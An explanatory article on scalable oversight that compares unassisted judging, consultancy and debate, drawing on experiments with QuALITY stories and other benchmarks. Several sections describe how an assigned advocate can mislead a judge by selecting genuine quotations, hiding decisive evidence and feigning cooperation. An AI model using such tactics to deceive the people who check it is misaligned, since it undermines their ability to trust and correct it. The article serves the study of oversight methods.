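# Consultancy versus debate: one advocate or two before a judge who can be misled

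## The three arrangements: no help, one advocate, two opposed advocates

Consultancy and debate are two ways for a judge, who must decide on an answer but cannot check it, to try to get the right one from experts who can. In consultancy, one expert argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. In debate, two experts argue for opposite answers before the judge. AI safety researchers compare the two with each other and with a judge who gets no help, because they expect people to rely increasingly on AI systems that know more than their users and may not report what they know accurately.

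The wider problem is called scalable oversight, a term that goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). The paper describes it mostly as a problem of time, because training a system takes feedback on many attempts and nobody can inspect each one carefully. Someone training a machine to clean an office would like to reward work that still pleases the owner after hours of inspection, but settles for a quicker signal, such as whether any dirt shows on the floor. The two signals mostly agree, but when they don't, the machine can be rewarded for work the owner would be unhappy with.

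Later work shifted the emphasis from time to ability. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems more intelligent than humans. Extra time is little help to a judge who cannot follow the answer. The worry applies to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models in which people rate outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is.

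People have the same problem with human experts, as a patient does with a surgeon. An OpenAI team argued in a *Writeup* of its 2019 research on debate that if laypeople can find a way to make human experts give helpful answers, similar methods might train machines, and that if they cannot, training machines with superhuman expertise will probably be hard too. So experiments with human advocates count as evidence here.

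Any such experiment needs a judge who cannot find the answer and an experimenter who already knows it and can therefore score the judge's decisions. The usual solution is to give the advocates information the judge lacks. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed debate as a training method, described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". In the paper's small trial, two programs saw a handwritten digit hidden from the judge and took turns revealing single pixels of it.

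### One question under each arrangement

In an invented story, Maren tends a signal lamp on a remote moon and refuses to board the last supply ship of the year. A judge who has not read the story is asked why Maren refuses. Answer A is that she wants to keep the lamp burning for her brother, whose ship is missing. Answer B is that she has caught a fever and does not want to infect the crew. B is correct, but the story makes it plain only near the end that the lamp was her excuse.

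In unassisted judging, the judge sees only the question and the two answers and picks one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, call this the naive judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call it direct question answering. When the question is about a story the judge hasn't read, this baseline is close to guesswork, because the judge can only pick the answer that sounds more like part of a story. The baseline can be harder to beat on other tasks. A judge who can see a whole arithmetic problem can try to solve it, so an advocate is worth having only if the judge does better with the advocate than alone.

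In consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced, the judge still sees both answers but now talks with a consultant who has read the story. A coin toss decides which answer the consultant must defend, and the judge does not know the result. Suppose the coin picks A. The consultant quotes Maren telling the captain that somebody has to keep the light burning, and describes the brother's last message. The judge asks whether anything else might be keeping her there. The consultant quotes a line about how tired she is after the winter watch and attributes it to lonely work. Every quotation is genuine, but the judge never learns about the fever. If the coin had picked B, the consultant would have brought up the fever immediately, and the judge would probably have answered correctly.

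Something close to consultancy happens whenever a person asks a chatbot a question, hears its reasons, and decides whether to believe it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes this comparison explicitly. Unlike the consultant's answer, though, the chatbot's is not assigned at random.

In debate, a second advocate who has also read the story defends B. Each advocate writes an opening statement without seeing the other's. The advocate for A gives the speech about the lamp, while the advocate for B quotes Maren pulling her sleeve down over the marks on her wrist before the captain comes in. A's advocate answers that the marks are burns from the lamp. B's advocate then quotes the ship's medical notice, which warns that the fever shows first on the wrists. The judge started with a question about a stranger's motives and now has to decide whether some marks are burns or symptoms,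 and has a quotation that bears directly on the answer.

The working rules vary between laboratories. Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop, and scored the judge by

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked to continue. Leaving the time charge aside, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1. One who puts 90% on the correct answer scores about −0.15, and one who puts 90% on the wrong answer about −3.3. Under this rule a judge does best on average by reporting exactly the confidence they have. The time charge is there because debaters who could go on forever would end up revealing the whole story, and the judge would no longer need them. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to that debater's answer, whether or not it was true.

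Khan and colleagues instead fixed the length at three rounds. They gave a consultant 300 words per argument and each debater 150, so that the judge had about the same amount to read either way. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's allowance for the same reason. Otherwise, debate might do better merely because two advocates can say more than one.

### Why a coin picks the consultant's answer

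A coin toss decides whether the consultant argues for the right or the wrong answer, so that the judge's score measures the judge's ability to tell them apart. If consultants were right nine times in ten, a judge who believed everything would score 90% without exercising any judgement. With a fair coin, the same judge scores 50%, and so does one who disbelieves everything.

Let *h* be the share of honest consultants (those assigned the correct answer) whom the judge believes, and *d* the share of dishonest consultants (those assigned the incorrect one) whom the judge believes. Then

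judge accuracy = ½*h* + ½(1 − *d*).

A judge who believes 90% of honest consultants (*h*) and 50% of dishonest ones (*d*) is right 70% of the time. Accuracy exceeds 50% only if *h* exceeds *d*, meaning the judge finds honest consultants more convincing than dishonest ones. If a consultant is so persuasive that the judge always agrees, *h* and *d* are both 100% and accuracy is 50%. In practice, Khan and colleagues, like Kenton and colleagues, ran every question twice, once with the consultant on each side, and averaged the results.

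The even split also puts consultancy on equal terms with debate, where one of the two answers is always right and the judge has no advance reason to favour either advocate. It builds in the failure the experimenters are worried about, an untrustworthy expert, which they have to create because today's models mostly try to give correct answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) explicitly uses the hidden story to create the gap in ability and the forced even split to create the misalignment.

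Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, object that a model may argue badly for an answer it would never have endorsed, so they let their consultant defend its own solution. Their objection is a good one if the aim is to predict how people will fare with ordinary assistants, which are right far more than half the time. It has less force if the aim is to learn what a judge can do against an untrustworthy expert, which is the case Michael and colleagues had in mind when they called consultancy a worst-case variant of RLHF.

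### The reading task

Much of the evidence comes from one set of reading questions, QuALITY, which Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built to test how well models understand long documents. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Hired writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, read each passage in full and wrote multiple-choice questions with four options. Two groups of readers then tried the questions, one with no time limit and the other with 40 seconds to skim or search the text and another five to answer. If most of the time-limited readers got a question wrong, it went into the hard subset, which makes up about half of the 6,737 questions. The majority vote of new readers with unlimited time matched the official answer on 89% of the hard questions.

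Michael and colleagues narrowed this material further for their debate experiments. They kept only science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain texts, and only hard questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly. They also dropped questions that a sentence or two of context would answer, because either side could have settled those with one quotation. Of the four answer options, they kept the correct one and the wrong one that readers had most often named as the best decoy. Fiction is useful here because general knowledge does not help the judge choose between the answers. In 91% of the debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

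The judge sees only the parts of the story that the advocates quote. In the 2023 experiment, each debater could quote up to 250 characters per turn from stories averaging 27,700 characters, so the two together could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. The software marked genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues used a similar tool and told judges to trust only verified quotations. Without that check, a dishonest advocate could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right, and a judge who had never seen the original would have no way to tell. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, judges did worse in both consultancy and debate. Because verification mostly rules out forged quotations, the hidden-passage task tests whether advocates can mislead a judge through which passages they select and how they interpret them.

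### Hidden information and unequal ability

One way to make the judge weaker than the advocates is to hide the story from the judge. The other is a capability gap, where everyone sees the same material but the advocates reason about it better than the judge does. Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the 2018 proposal, asked in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?"

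An advocate's contribution depends on whether the judge lacks evidence or the ability to reason from it. If the passage is hidden, the judge cannot work out what is on Maren's wrist by reasoning alone, so even a clumsy advocate is useful if it provides the right quotation. With a capability gap, the judge already has the evidence but has failed to see what follows from it. An advocate then has to supply reasoning that the judge can check, and a judge too weak to check it may be no better off. Elasky and colleagues suspect that some of the gains on hidden passages came from advocates supplying evidence, and would shrink where the judge already has all of it.

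Their own experiments use programming problems and visual logic puzzles that the judge sees in full. They measure the gap by how often each model solves the task alone. In one pairing, the stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5% of the puzzles and the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. Kenton and colleagues tested both kinds of gap. The judge lacks the article in three reading tasks, and has all the information but less skill in six others, which include mathematics, logic and questions about images.

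Carro and colleagues had a strong model argue before human judges about obscure scientific developments such as mirror life, again with no hidden text. This setting is also closer to real supervision because people already have opinions about science, and the experimenters arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken one. Judges who are asked about a story they haven't read start with no opinion, which makes measurement cleaner but may well make every method that depends on an open-minded judge look better than it is.

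### The hope behind debate

Irving and colleagues based their 2018 proposal on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their example, one debater proposes a holiday in Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. Each reply attacks the point just made, so the debate follows one line of argument without having to cover everything that could be said about Alaska and Bali. It ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge then has to settle only the last point, and a liar has to defend the lie wherever the opponent chooses to attack it. A lone consultant faces such challenges only if the judge can raise them.

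In the original debate proposal, the debaters chose their own answers and could even choose the same one, so neither had to lie. Experimenters usually make one debater defend a false answer because this is a harsher test. If the honest debater beats every liar, honesty is the winning strategy, and a system trained to win should end up honest. Whether honesty wins depends on several conditions, and Irving and colleagues treated it as an open empirical question.

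The two advocates must be about equally skilled, because a much stronger debater can tell lies that the opponent cannot expose. Irving and colleagues proposed having a model debate a copy of itself, which gives both sides the same skill but does not guarantee that the true answer is as easy to argue for as the false one.

The judge must also be able to follow the decisive step, but need not understand the whole subject. The 2018 paper describes a hypothetical dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow the dispute to one inference, and the judge checks whether the conclusion follows from statements both sides accept, without knowing what many of the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, and asked whether a debater might slip in a step that looks logical but hides a flaw.

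Finally, both debaters must play close to their best. The theoretical case concerns equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone. Real systems only approach equilibrium, and Irving and colleagues admitted that their hope for honest behaviour near it was far from a solid argument. If the advocate for B overlooks the line about Maren's sleeve, the advocate for A may well win with a false answer. Even debaters who learn to be honest during training could lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one of them could go back to lying and win for a while.

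## How one advocate can win with a false answer

A consultant who has to defend a false answer can do so without making anything up, because they choose which parts of the story the judge sees. Most long stories contain a few lines that fit a wrong answer, especially one that readers have named as the best decoy.

### True quotations for a false answer

Michael and colleagues published the transcript of a session in which a consultant convinced the judge of a false answer. In the story, "The Cool War", a Soviet spy called Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cuban agents, and the question was why. The correct answer is that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats, but the consultant had to argue that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. Shortly before the sale, Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States," which gave the consultant an excellent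 quotation to support the false answer.

The quotation is genuine, but Pashkov is talking to people he is about to frame, so what he tells them is poor evidence of what he wants. A judge can see that only after learning about the frame-up, which comes later in the story. Pashkov pockets one of the Cubans' invoices during the sale, then leaves it on the front seat of a stolen car. The Cubans are arrested and complain that a "fat little Russian" has framed them.

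The consultant included the line about Pashkov pocketing the invoice, but the judge couldn't know it mattered because the consultant never mentioned the car. When the judge asked what evidence someone might use to defend the other answer, the consultant brought up the arrest and said it would be hard to argue convincingly. After eleven turns from the consultant, the judge gave the wrong answer a 60% probability and said that "evidence could be being hidden here". The judge was right, but still had nothing to weigh against the quotation.

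In a debate on the same question, the advocate for the wrong answer used the same line about disturbances, and after the opening statements the judge was 70% confident in that answer. The opponent then quoted the passage about the invoice in the stolen car. After three rounds, the judge was 99% confident in the correct answer. Michael and colleagues picked this question because debate succeeded on it and consultancy failed. It therefore illustrates how a consultant can mislead a judge, but doesn't show how often that happens.

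The judge's main difficulty is interpreting what the consultant leaves out. If an answer is true, the story usually contains little evidence against it for an honest consultant to reveal. If the answer is false, there is probably strong evidence against it, which a dishonest consultant will hide. Either way, the judge hears almost nothing against the answer. Suppose that 95% of honest consultants and 90% of dishonest ones finish a session without revealing any serious contrary evidence. A judge who initially gave the answer a 50% chance of being true, and heard no such evidence, should raise that to 95/(95 + 90), or about 51%.

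Asking the consultant directly for contrary evidence may not help. Michael and colleagues recorded tactics that came up in feedback sessions with their participants. A dishonest consultant can claim that the story contains no evidence for the other answer. Because the judge may wonder why anyone would write an answer option that nothing supports, the consultant can instead appear cooperative and offer some evidence. The consultant in the Pashkov session did roughly this by mentioning the arrest and leaving out the car.

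Honest consultants have the same problem. They can't prove that nothing in the story contradicts their answer without quoting all of it, and in consultancies between humans the judge saw only 5.8% of the text on average. A suspicious judge may therefore reject a true answer.

False cases can also resemble true ones in style. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o argue with people about whether claims concerning COVID-19 were true, and gave it reference sources to cite. Two language models then labelled the persuasive strategies in the transcripts. The most common strategy was to present conflicting evidence, whether the consultant argued for the right answer or the wrong one. They found it in 43% to 48% of the cases for a wrong answer and 52% to 56% of those for a right one. Appeals to empathy and attempts to build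 rapport were rare on both sides, so learning to distrust emotional appeals would have given a judge little protection here.

Still, a dishonest consultant can't just keep quiet. The judge knows which answer the consultant is defending, so refusing to provide evidence would look like admitting there isn't any. A false answer will usually have fewer good quotations to support it, so the consultant must exaggerate what the available ones show. The judge's chance of choosing the right answer depends on noticing the exaggeration.

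### How much a judge's agreement is worth

The judge's accuracy in consultancy is (*h* + 1 − *d*)/2, where *h* and *d* are the shares of honest and dishonest consultants the judge believes.

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time, and judges were right in 74% of all human consultancies. If half the consultants were honest, *h*, the rate at which judges were right with an honest consultant, must be about 2 × 0.74 − 1 + 0.40, or 0.88.

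Now imagine 200 consultancies at these rates, 100 honest and 100 dishonest. Judges believe 88 of the honest consultants and 40 of the dishonest ones, so they accept the consultant's answer 128 times and are right in 88 of those cases. In general,

probability that an accepted answer is correct = *h*/(*h* + *d*),

which here is 0.88/1.28, or 69%. Judges reject the consultant's answer in the other 72 cases and are right in 60 of them, or 83%. So these judges were more reliable when they disbelieved the consultant than when they agreed. That matters for any training method that rewards a model for winning people's agreement, because it would reward all 128 accepted answers, including the 40 false ones.

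If dishonest consultants win more often while honest ones still win 88% of the time, both accuracy and the value of agreement fall. With *d* at 60%, judges are right 64% of the time overall and 59% of the time when they accept an answer. With *d* at 80%, the figures are 54% and 52%. When *d* reaches 88%, dishonest consultants win as often as honest ones, and both figures are 50%, no better than chance.

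Rahman and colleagues later recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19. In total across the sessions they report, judges ended up agreeing with 183 of 218 consultants who argued for the correct answer (84%) and 144 of 230 who argued for an incorrect one (63%). Overall accuracy was 60%. If half the consultants had argued for the correct answer, about 57% of the answers judges accepted would have been correct.

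In the experiment by Carro and colleagues on obscure science, the consultant was a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The judges were 48.75% accurate after the consultancy. Rearranging the formula gives *h* − *d* = 2 × accuracy − 1, so with an even split between right and wrong consultants, these judges believed the wrong ones more often by 2.5 percentage points. A gap that small could easily be chance, so as far as the experiment could detect, the judges' agreement with a consultant was no evidence that the consultant was right.

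A weak judge can produce the same collapse. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the AI judge used by Khan and colleagues believed the consultant about 90% of the time, and called that judge far too exploitable. Khan and colleagues report 54% accuracy for consultancy with that kind of judge. Together, these figures imply that it believed roughly 94% of honest consultants (*h*) and 86% of dishonest ones (*d*). Both rates therefore depend on the consultant and the judge, and a high *d* may reflect a skilful liar, a credulous judge or both.

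All these calculations also depend on the coin toss that picks the consultant's answer. If consultants defended the correct answer three times in four, and judges believed honest and dishonest consultants at the same rates as in the 2023 experiment, the answers judges accepted would be correct 87% of the time instead of 69%.

In practice, people who know that a system is usually right may also defer to it more. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that random assignment can't test this directly, because it leaves out the case where the judge knows which answer the model itself thinks is right. That knowledge alone might bias the judge enough to undermine any help that follows.

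### The 2023 experiment

Michael and colleagues wanted advocates who were good at arguing, so they recruited 12 of their 19 participants from New York University's debate team. These 12 were undergraduates with at least a year of competitive experience each. Six others were members of the research team, and the last was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. The same people served as advocates and judges, though nobody judged more than one question about any story. The judge learned the correct answer after every session, because the researchers wanted judges to improve as much as possible in a limited number of attempts.

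The researchers also tried GPT-4 as the advocate. They instructed it never to concede its assigned answer and gave it two example sessions between humans. The judges were always people. The same logarithmic scoring rule, with its penalty for extra rounds, applied in all four conditions. The researchers collected 413 sessions between February and August 2023.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quoted characters per round (limit 500) | Average judge score | Calibration error |
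|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

With human advocates, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (*p* = 0.04). Some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong official answer. Using the debaters' ratings of the answers, the researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would have been right only about 92.5% of the time. Debate therefore achieved about 80% of the possible improvement over guessing, and consultancy about 56%.

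Debates were also shorter, with 68% as many rounds as consultancies and 61% as much quoted text. Two debaters wrote more per round than one consultant, though, so the total amount of argument differed less. Multiplying the averages gives about 3,600 characters for a debate and 4,000 for a consultancy. The judge learned much more per round from human debate, which gave an average of 0.09 bits of information about the correct answer, compared with 0.01 for human consultancy.

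Consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters did, yet informed the judge less. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge has no reason to take a lone consultant's word for anything, so the consultant has to keep producing quotations. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible when an opponent who has read the story fails to refute it, so the debater may not need to quote anything. A dishonest consultant can also use up the quotation allowance on passages that don't bear on the decisive point. The researchers found that in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

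The calibration error measures how far judges' confidence was from their accuracy. The researchers sorted final judgements into bands ten points wide, such as 70% to 80% confident, and compared the confidence in each band with the share of judgements that were correct. The error was 0.11 for human debate and 0.17 for human consultancy, where zero is perfect. In the probabilities they gave throughout the sessions, judges who were less than 90% confident were too cautious in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. Above 90%, they were overconfident in every condition. Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

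This overconfidence lowered the judges' scores considerably. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1, better than the human consultancy average of −1.24. The penalty for extra rounds, roughly 0.2 points, explains most of that gap. But before the penalty, judges who are right 74% of the time could have averaged about −0.83 by putting 74% on their preferred answer every time. Some of them were highly confident in false answers, which the logarithmic scoring rule penalizes heavily.

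The evidence for debate's ten-point advantage is fairly thin. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the number of sessions, runs from about zero to 20 points. This calculation treats the sessions as independent, although many shared a judge or a story. When Michael and colleagues allowed for differences in skill between judges, the odds of a correct judgement in human consultancy were about half those in human debate, and the result was only just significant (*p* = 0.0487).

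The researchers also didn't assign sessions to the four conditions at random. They developed consultancy only in June 2023 and added GPT-4 in July, and the pool of participants changed over those months. When regular feedback sessions began, the participants were experienced with human debates but still learning how to deal with consultants and GPT-4, which may have made debate look better than it was. The later start could also have helped consultancy, since some of its judges had already practised on debates for months. The analysis by judge accounts for the changing mix of people but can't fully separate the effect of format from that of practice.

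The result is best read as moderate evidence that an opponent helps when the advocates are skilled humans. The difference in accuracy might not have appeared in a slightly different sample. Two other findings strengthen the case for debate. The statistical evidence for debate's shorter sessions is much firmer, and the transcripts contain errors where an opponent could have supplied what the judge was missing.

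### Why judges did better when GPT-4 was lying

GPT-4 produced the opposite pattern from human consultants. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. In the formula, *h* was 0.74 and *d* was 0.13, so about 85% of the answers judges accepted from GPT-4 were correct, compared with 69% for human consultants.

Michael and colleagues think the main reason is that GPT-4 was bad at arguing for false answers. Judges learned to ask it to summarize the whole story or to discuss the other answer, and it often responded with a clumsy lie or a good case for the opposite side. Either response could make a judge nearly certain that it was defending the wrong answer. When GPT-4 was honest, judges got no comparable evidence that it was right. They saw an unconvincing advocate and couldn't rule out that they had missed a lie.

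GPT-4's training probably contributed to its weakness as a liar. Developers had used human feedback to make it helpful and honest, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that this may be part of the explanation. Khan and colleagues make a similar point about the models they tested, which already argued well for correct answers and poorly for incorrect ones. When they selected consultants' arguments for persuasiveness, the consultants arguing for incorrect answers gained more, perhaps because they had more room to improve. GPT-4's poor performance in 2023 is therefore weak evidence about what a model would do if it had been trained to deceive, or even just to persuade.

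Comparing GPT-4 with the human consultants shows how a more persuasive advocate can make the judge less accurate. Judges believed the humans more often than GPT-4, by about 14 percentage points when the consultants were honest and 27 when they were dishonest. Accuracy changes by half the difference between those two gains, which accounts for the drop from 80% with GPT-4 to 74% with humans. The drop was not statistically significant, and the humans and GPT-4 differed in many ways besides persuasiveness.

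The reversed pattern also seems to be unusual. GPT-4o showed the usual pattern in the COVID-19 experiment, where judges were right 84% of the time with a correct consultant and 37% with an incorrect one. Kenton and colleagues found the same with language models as judges, even when the consultant chose which answer to defend. A consultant that chooses a wrong answer may well be mistaken rather than lying, so the judge has no clumsy lie to catch.

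GPT-4's weakness as a liar also helps to explain why adding an opponent didn't make judges more accurate. They were right in 78% of GPT-4 debates and 80% of GPT-4 consultancies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An opponent is useful mainly for exposing what a dishonest advocate hides, and GPT-4 revealed much of that when it argued alone.

GPT-4 was also a weak opponent. In debates it used only about a quarter of its quotation allowance on new material, and 35% of its quoted text repeated its earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. Judges rated how well debaters responded to each other's arguments at an average of 1.6 out of 5 for GPT-4 and 2.5 for humans, on a scale starting at 1. When two copies of GPT-4 debated the question about Pashkov, both found the decisive passage about the invoice in the stolen car. But the advocate for the wrong answer called the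 framing another way of causing trouble near America, and both kept returning to the same line about disturbances. The judge gave up with a 65% probability on the correct answer and described the argument as "circular".

The GPT-4 result is therefore weak evidence about debate between capable models. Michael and colleagues thought better prompting might have improved GPT-4's performance. Khan and colleagues later used the newer GPT-4 Turbo and picked the most persuasive of 16 candidate arguments at each turn. With those advocates, human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. Judges in consultancies again went wrong mainly when the consultant argued for the false answer.

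## Is a persuasive advocate worse than no help?

A dishonest consultant can talk a judge into a false answer that the judge might have avoided without an advocate. Whether consultancy is worse than no help on average depends on how much weight the judge gives the consultant's case and how often the judge would have been right alone.

### Why an ideal judge cannot lose by listening

An ideal judge never loses accuracy on average by hearing a consultant, however persuasive or dishonest the consultant is. The judge first forms a view from the question alone, and drops it only when the consultant's case makes the other answer more likely than not. Some of these changes will be mistakes, but more will be corrections.

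Suppose the judge thinks answer A is 70% likely to be true, and the consultant defends B. A fair coin decided whether the consultant would be honest, so the consultant was as likely to defend B if B is true as if B is false. The judge therefore learns nothing from the choice of B and has to go by the case itself. By Bayes' rule,

odds on B after listening = (0.3/0.7) × (chance that an honest consultant would make this case ÷ chance that a dishonest one would).

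The judge should switch to B only if the second ratio is above 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. With the 95% and 90% rates imagined earlier, a session that reveals nothing damaging has a ratio of only about 1.06, so an ideal judge would stay with A.

The same reasoning works for any starting view. Let *q* be the probability the judge gives A at the start, and *q*ₜ the probability after hearing a particular session *t*. A judge working alone picks the likelier answer and is right with probability max(*q*, 1 − *q*). Ideal judges can't predict which way the evidence will move them, so the average of *q*ₜ over all the sessions they might hear is *q*. It follows that

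average of max(*q*ₜ, 1 − *q*ₜ) ≥ max(*q*, 1 − *q*).

The two sides are equal if no session could change which answer the judge prefers. Otherwise, listening helps.

All this assumes that the judge knows how the consultant came to defend an answer, and how often honest and dishonest consultants make a case like this one. Suppose the judge wrongly thinks that consultants are right three times out of four. Then a consultant's defence of B counts as three-to-one evidence for B, which outweighs the judge's 70% confidence in A. The judge will adopt whatever answer the consultant defends. If a coin flip actually decides which answer that is, the judge will be right 50% of the time instead of 70%.

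A consultant can lower a judge's average accuracy only if the judge misjudges how much weight the consultant's case deserves. Usually the judge trusts it too much, but a suspicious judge can also abandon a right answer because the consultant defended it badly.

The damage is also hard to detect unless the judge could beat 50% alone. If consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always believes them will be right 50% of the time. That is no worse than guessing, but a judge who would have scored 85% alone loses 35 points.

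### Hidden passages: little to lose

In the hidden-passage experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges were more accurate with either format than with no help. A GPT-4 Turbo judge was right 48% of the time unassisted, 54% after consultancy and 76% after debate. For human judges, the figures were 60%, 78% and 88%.

The human test used 47 questions and 21 judges, who made 953 judgements. Khan and colleagues had started with 30 recruits and dropped nine, based on how well the recruits agreed with one another and explained their decisions. They didn't select on accuracy, because someone supervising a system that knows more than they do wouldn't have the right answers to check against. With the amount of reading held equal, debate's advantage over consultancy was statistically significant when judges read finished transcripts (*p* = 0.001) and narrowly so when they could question the advocates (*p*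 = 0.048).

The figure for unassisted people is less reliable. It comes from a separate run in January 2024, in which judges saw only the question and the two answers, and the run used a different set of 24 questions. A difference in difficulty could have moved the 60% by several points. It probably doesn't explain the whole 18-point gap between unassisted judging and consultancy, and it's even less likely to explain the whole 28-point gap between unassisted judging and debate.

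This human result is evidence that a lone advocate can help. People guessed right 60% of the time without a consultant. Believing every consultant would have lowered that to 50%, because half of them argued for a false answer, but accuracy rose to 78%. The consultants evidently gave judges quotations they could use. Simple gullibility was also fairly rare. After reading through the judges' mistakes, Khan and colleagues attributed only 14% of those in consultancies to a judge going along with a consultant who had offered no plausible evidence.

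The model judge's result is much weaker. Its unassisted accuracy was 48%, so it could have gained two points by believing every consultant. It actually gained six points, or about three questions out of 47. Khan and colleagues also ran the model judges on 400 questions, where debate again clearly beat both consultancy and no help. As the judge model improved, debate closed a larger share of the gap between unassisted judging and reading the whole story, while consultancy closed a smaller share.

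They also had the GPT-4 Turbo judge decide each case several times and took the majority verdict. This raised accuracy by four points in debate and lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy. A majority vote cancels out random errors, but it can't help if the same transcript misleads the judge nearly every time. The result suggests that many of the judge's mistakes in consultancy came from transcripts that misled it consistently.

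### When the judge can see the whole problem

According to the paper's abstract, "debate consistently helps both non-expert models and humans answer questions". A commenter on an AI safety forum objected that this claimed too much, because the experiment covered one dataset, the advocates knew more than the judge but were otherwise no cleverer, and the same team had got negative results elsewhere. The commenter thought readers should take the finding as a case where debate works well, and suggested that a more natural test would use physics questions and a weaker judge who could also try to solve them alone. In the conference version of the abstract, the reading task is named in the same sentence as the claim.

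Khan and colleagues first tried debate without any hidden text, and they report the negative results in their paper's appendix. With GPT-4 as both debaters and judge, debate did worse than GPT-4 answering alone under the best of several prompts on nine of ten benchmarks. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When GPT-4 debated and the weaker Claude 2 judged, Claude 2 did no better than it did alone. On a very hard science benchmark, the debaters didn't know enough to make a persuasive case. The team moved to hidden text partly because a judge who can't see the text has to rely on the advocates.

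These were brief attempts with models that had no training in debate, so they are only weak evidence against debate. They do show that the choice of task affected the results.

Kenton and colleagues then ran a larger test, close to the one the commenter wanted. They used 128 questions from each of nine datasets. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued as consultant or debater, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Sessions lasted three rounds, and debaters picked the best of four candidate arguments at each turn.

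The three tasks with a hidden text used the QuALITY stories, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and graduate-level science questions with an expert's explanation. The judge saw everything in the other six:

- exam questions across many subjects
- the same graduate-level science questions without the explanation
- school mathematics problems with solutions written as code
- formal logic puzzles
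- TruthfulQA
- college-level questions about images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge

On the three reading tasks, the results matched those of Khan and colleagues. Debate beat both consultancy and unassisted judging for every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, which did no better with a debate than without one. All four judges did best when they read the text themselves.

Debate also beat consultancy on the five text-only tasks with nothing hidden, but whether it beat no help depended on the judge. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with a debate than alone. GPT-3.5 did better (*p* = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.1). Kenton and colleagues think GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. On that reading, debate gave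 a small benefit or none, and even the small benefit is doubtful because one *p*-value of 0.037 among several comparisons could easily be luck.

Consultancy looks worse than no help. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better alone than with a debate, and debate beat consultancy, so both judges must have done worst with a consultant. On the image questions, judges also did significantly worse with a consultant than without help, while debate and no help did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.11). An ideal judge could have avoided these losses by ignoring the transcript.

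There are a few possible reasons why the judge models didn't ignore the advocate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judges had been trained to answer questions directly and were less used to weighing a dispute. In tests on programming problems and visual puzzles, Elasky and colleagues found that hearing a one-sided defence made judges more likely to endorse an answer, whether or not it was correct. Some judges may also have trusted the advocates too little. When Kenton and colleagues asked judges to write out their own reasoning before deciding, accuracy stayed the same or fell, perhaps because weak judges then relied on that reasoning over better reasoning in the transcript.

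### People who already have an opinion

People usually know something about a question before they hear an advocate, so a persuasive one can make their answers less accurate. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, judges first said without help whether a claim was true, then heard a consultant or a debate and answered again. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancy and rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debate, with 448 sessions of each.

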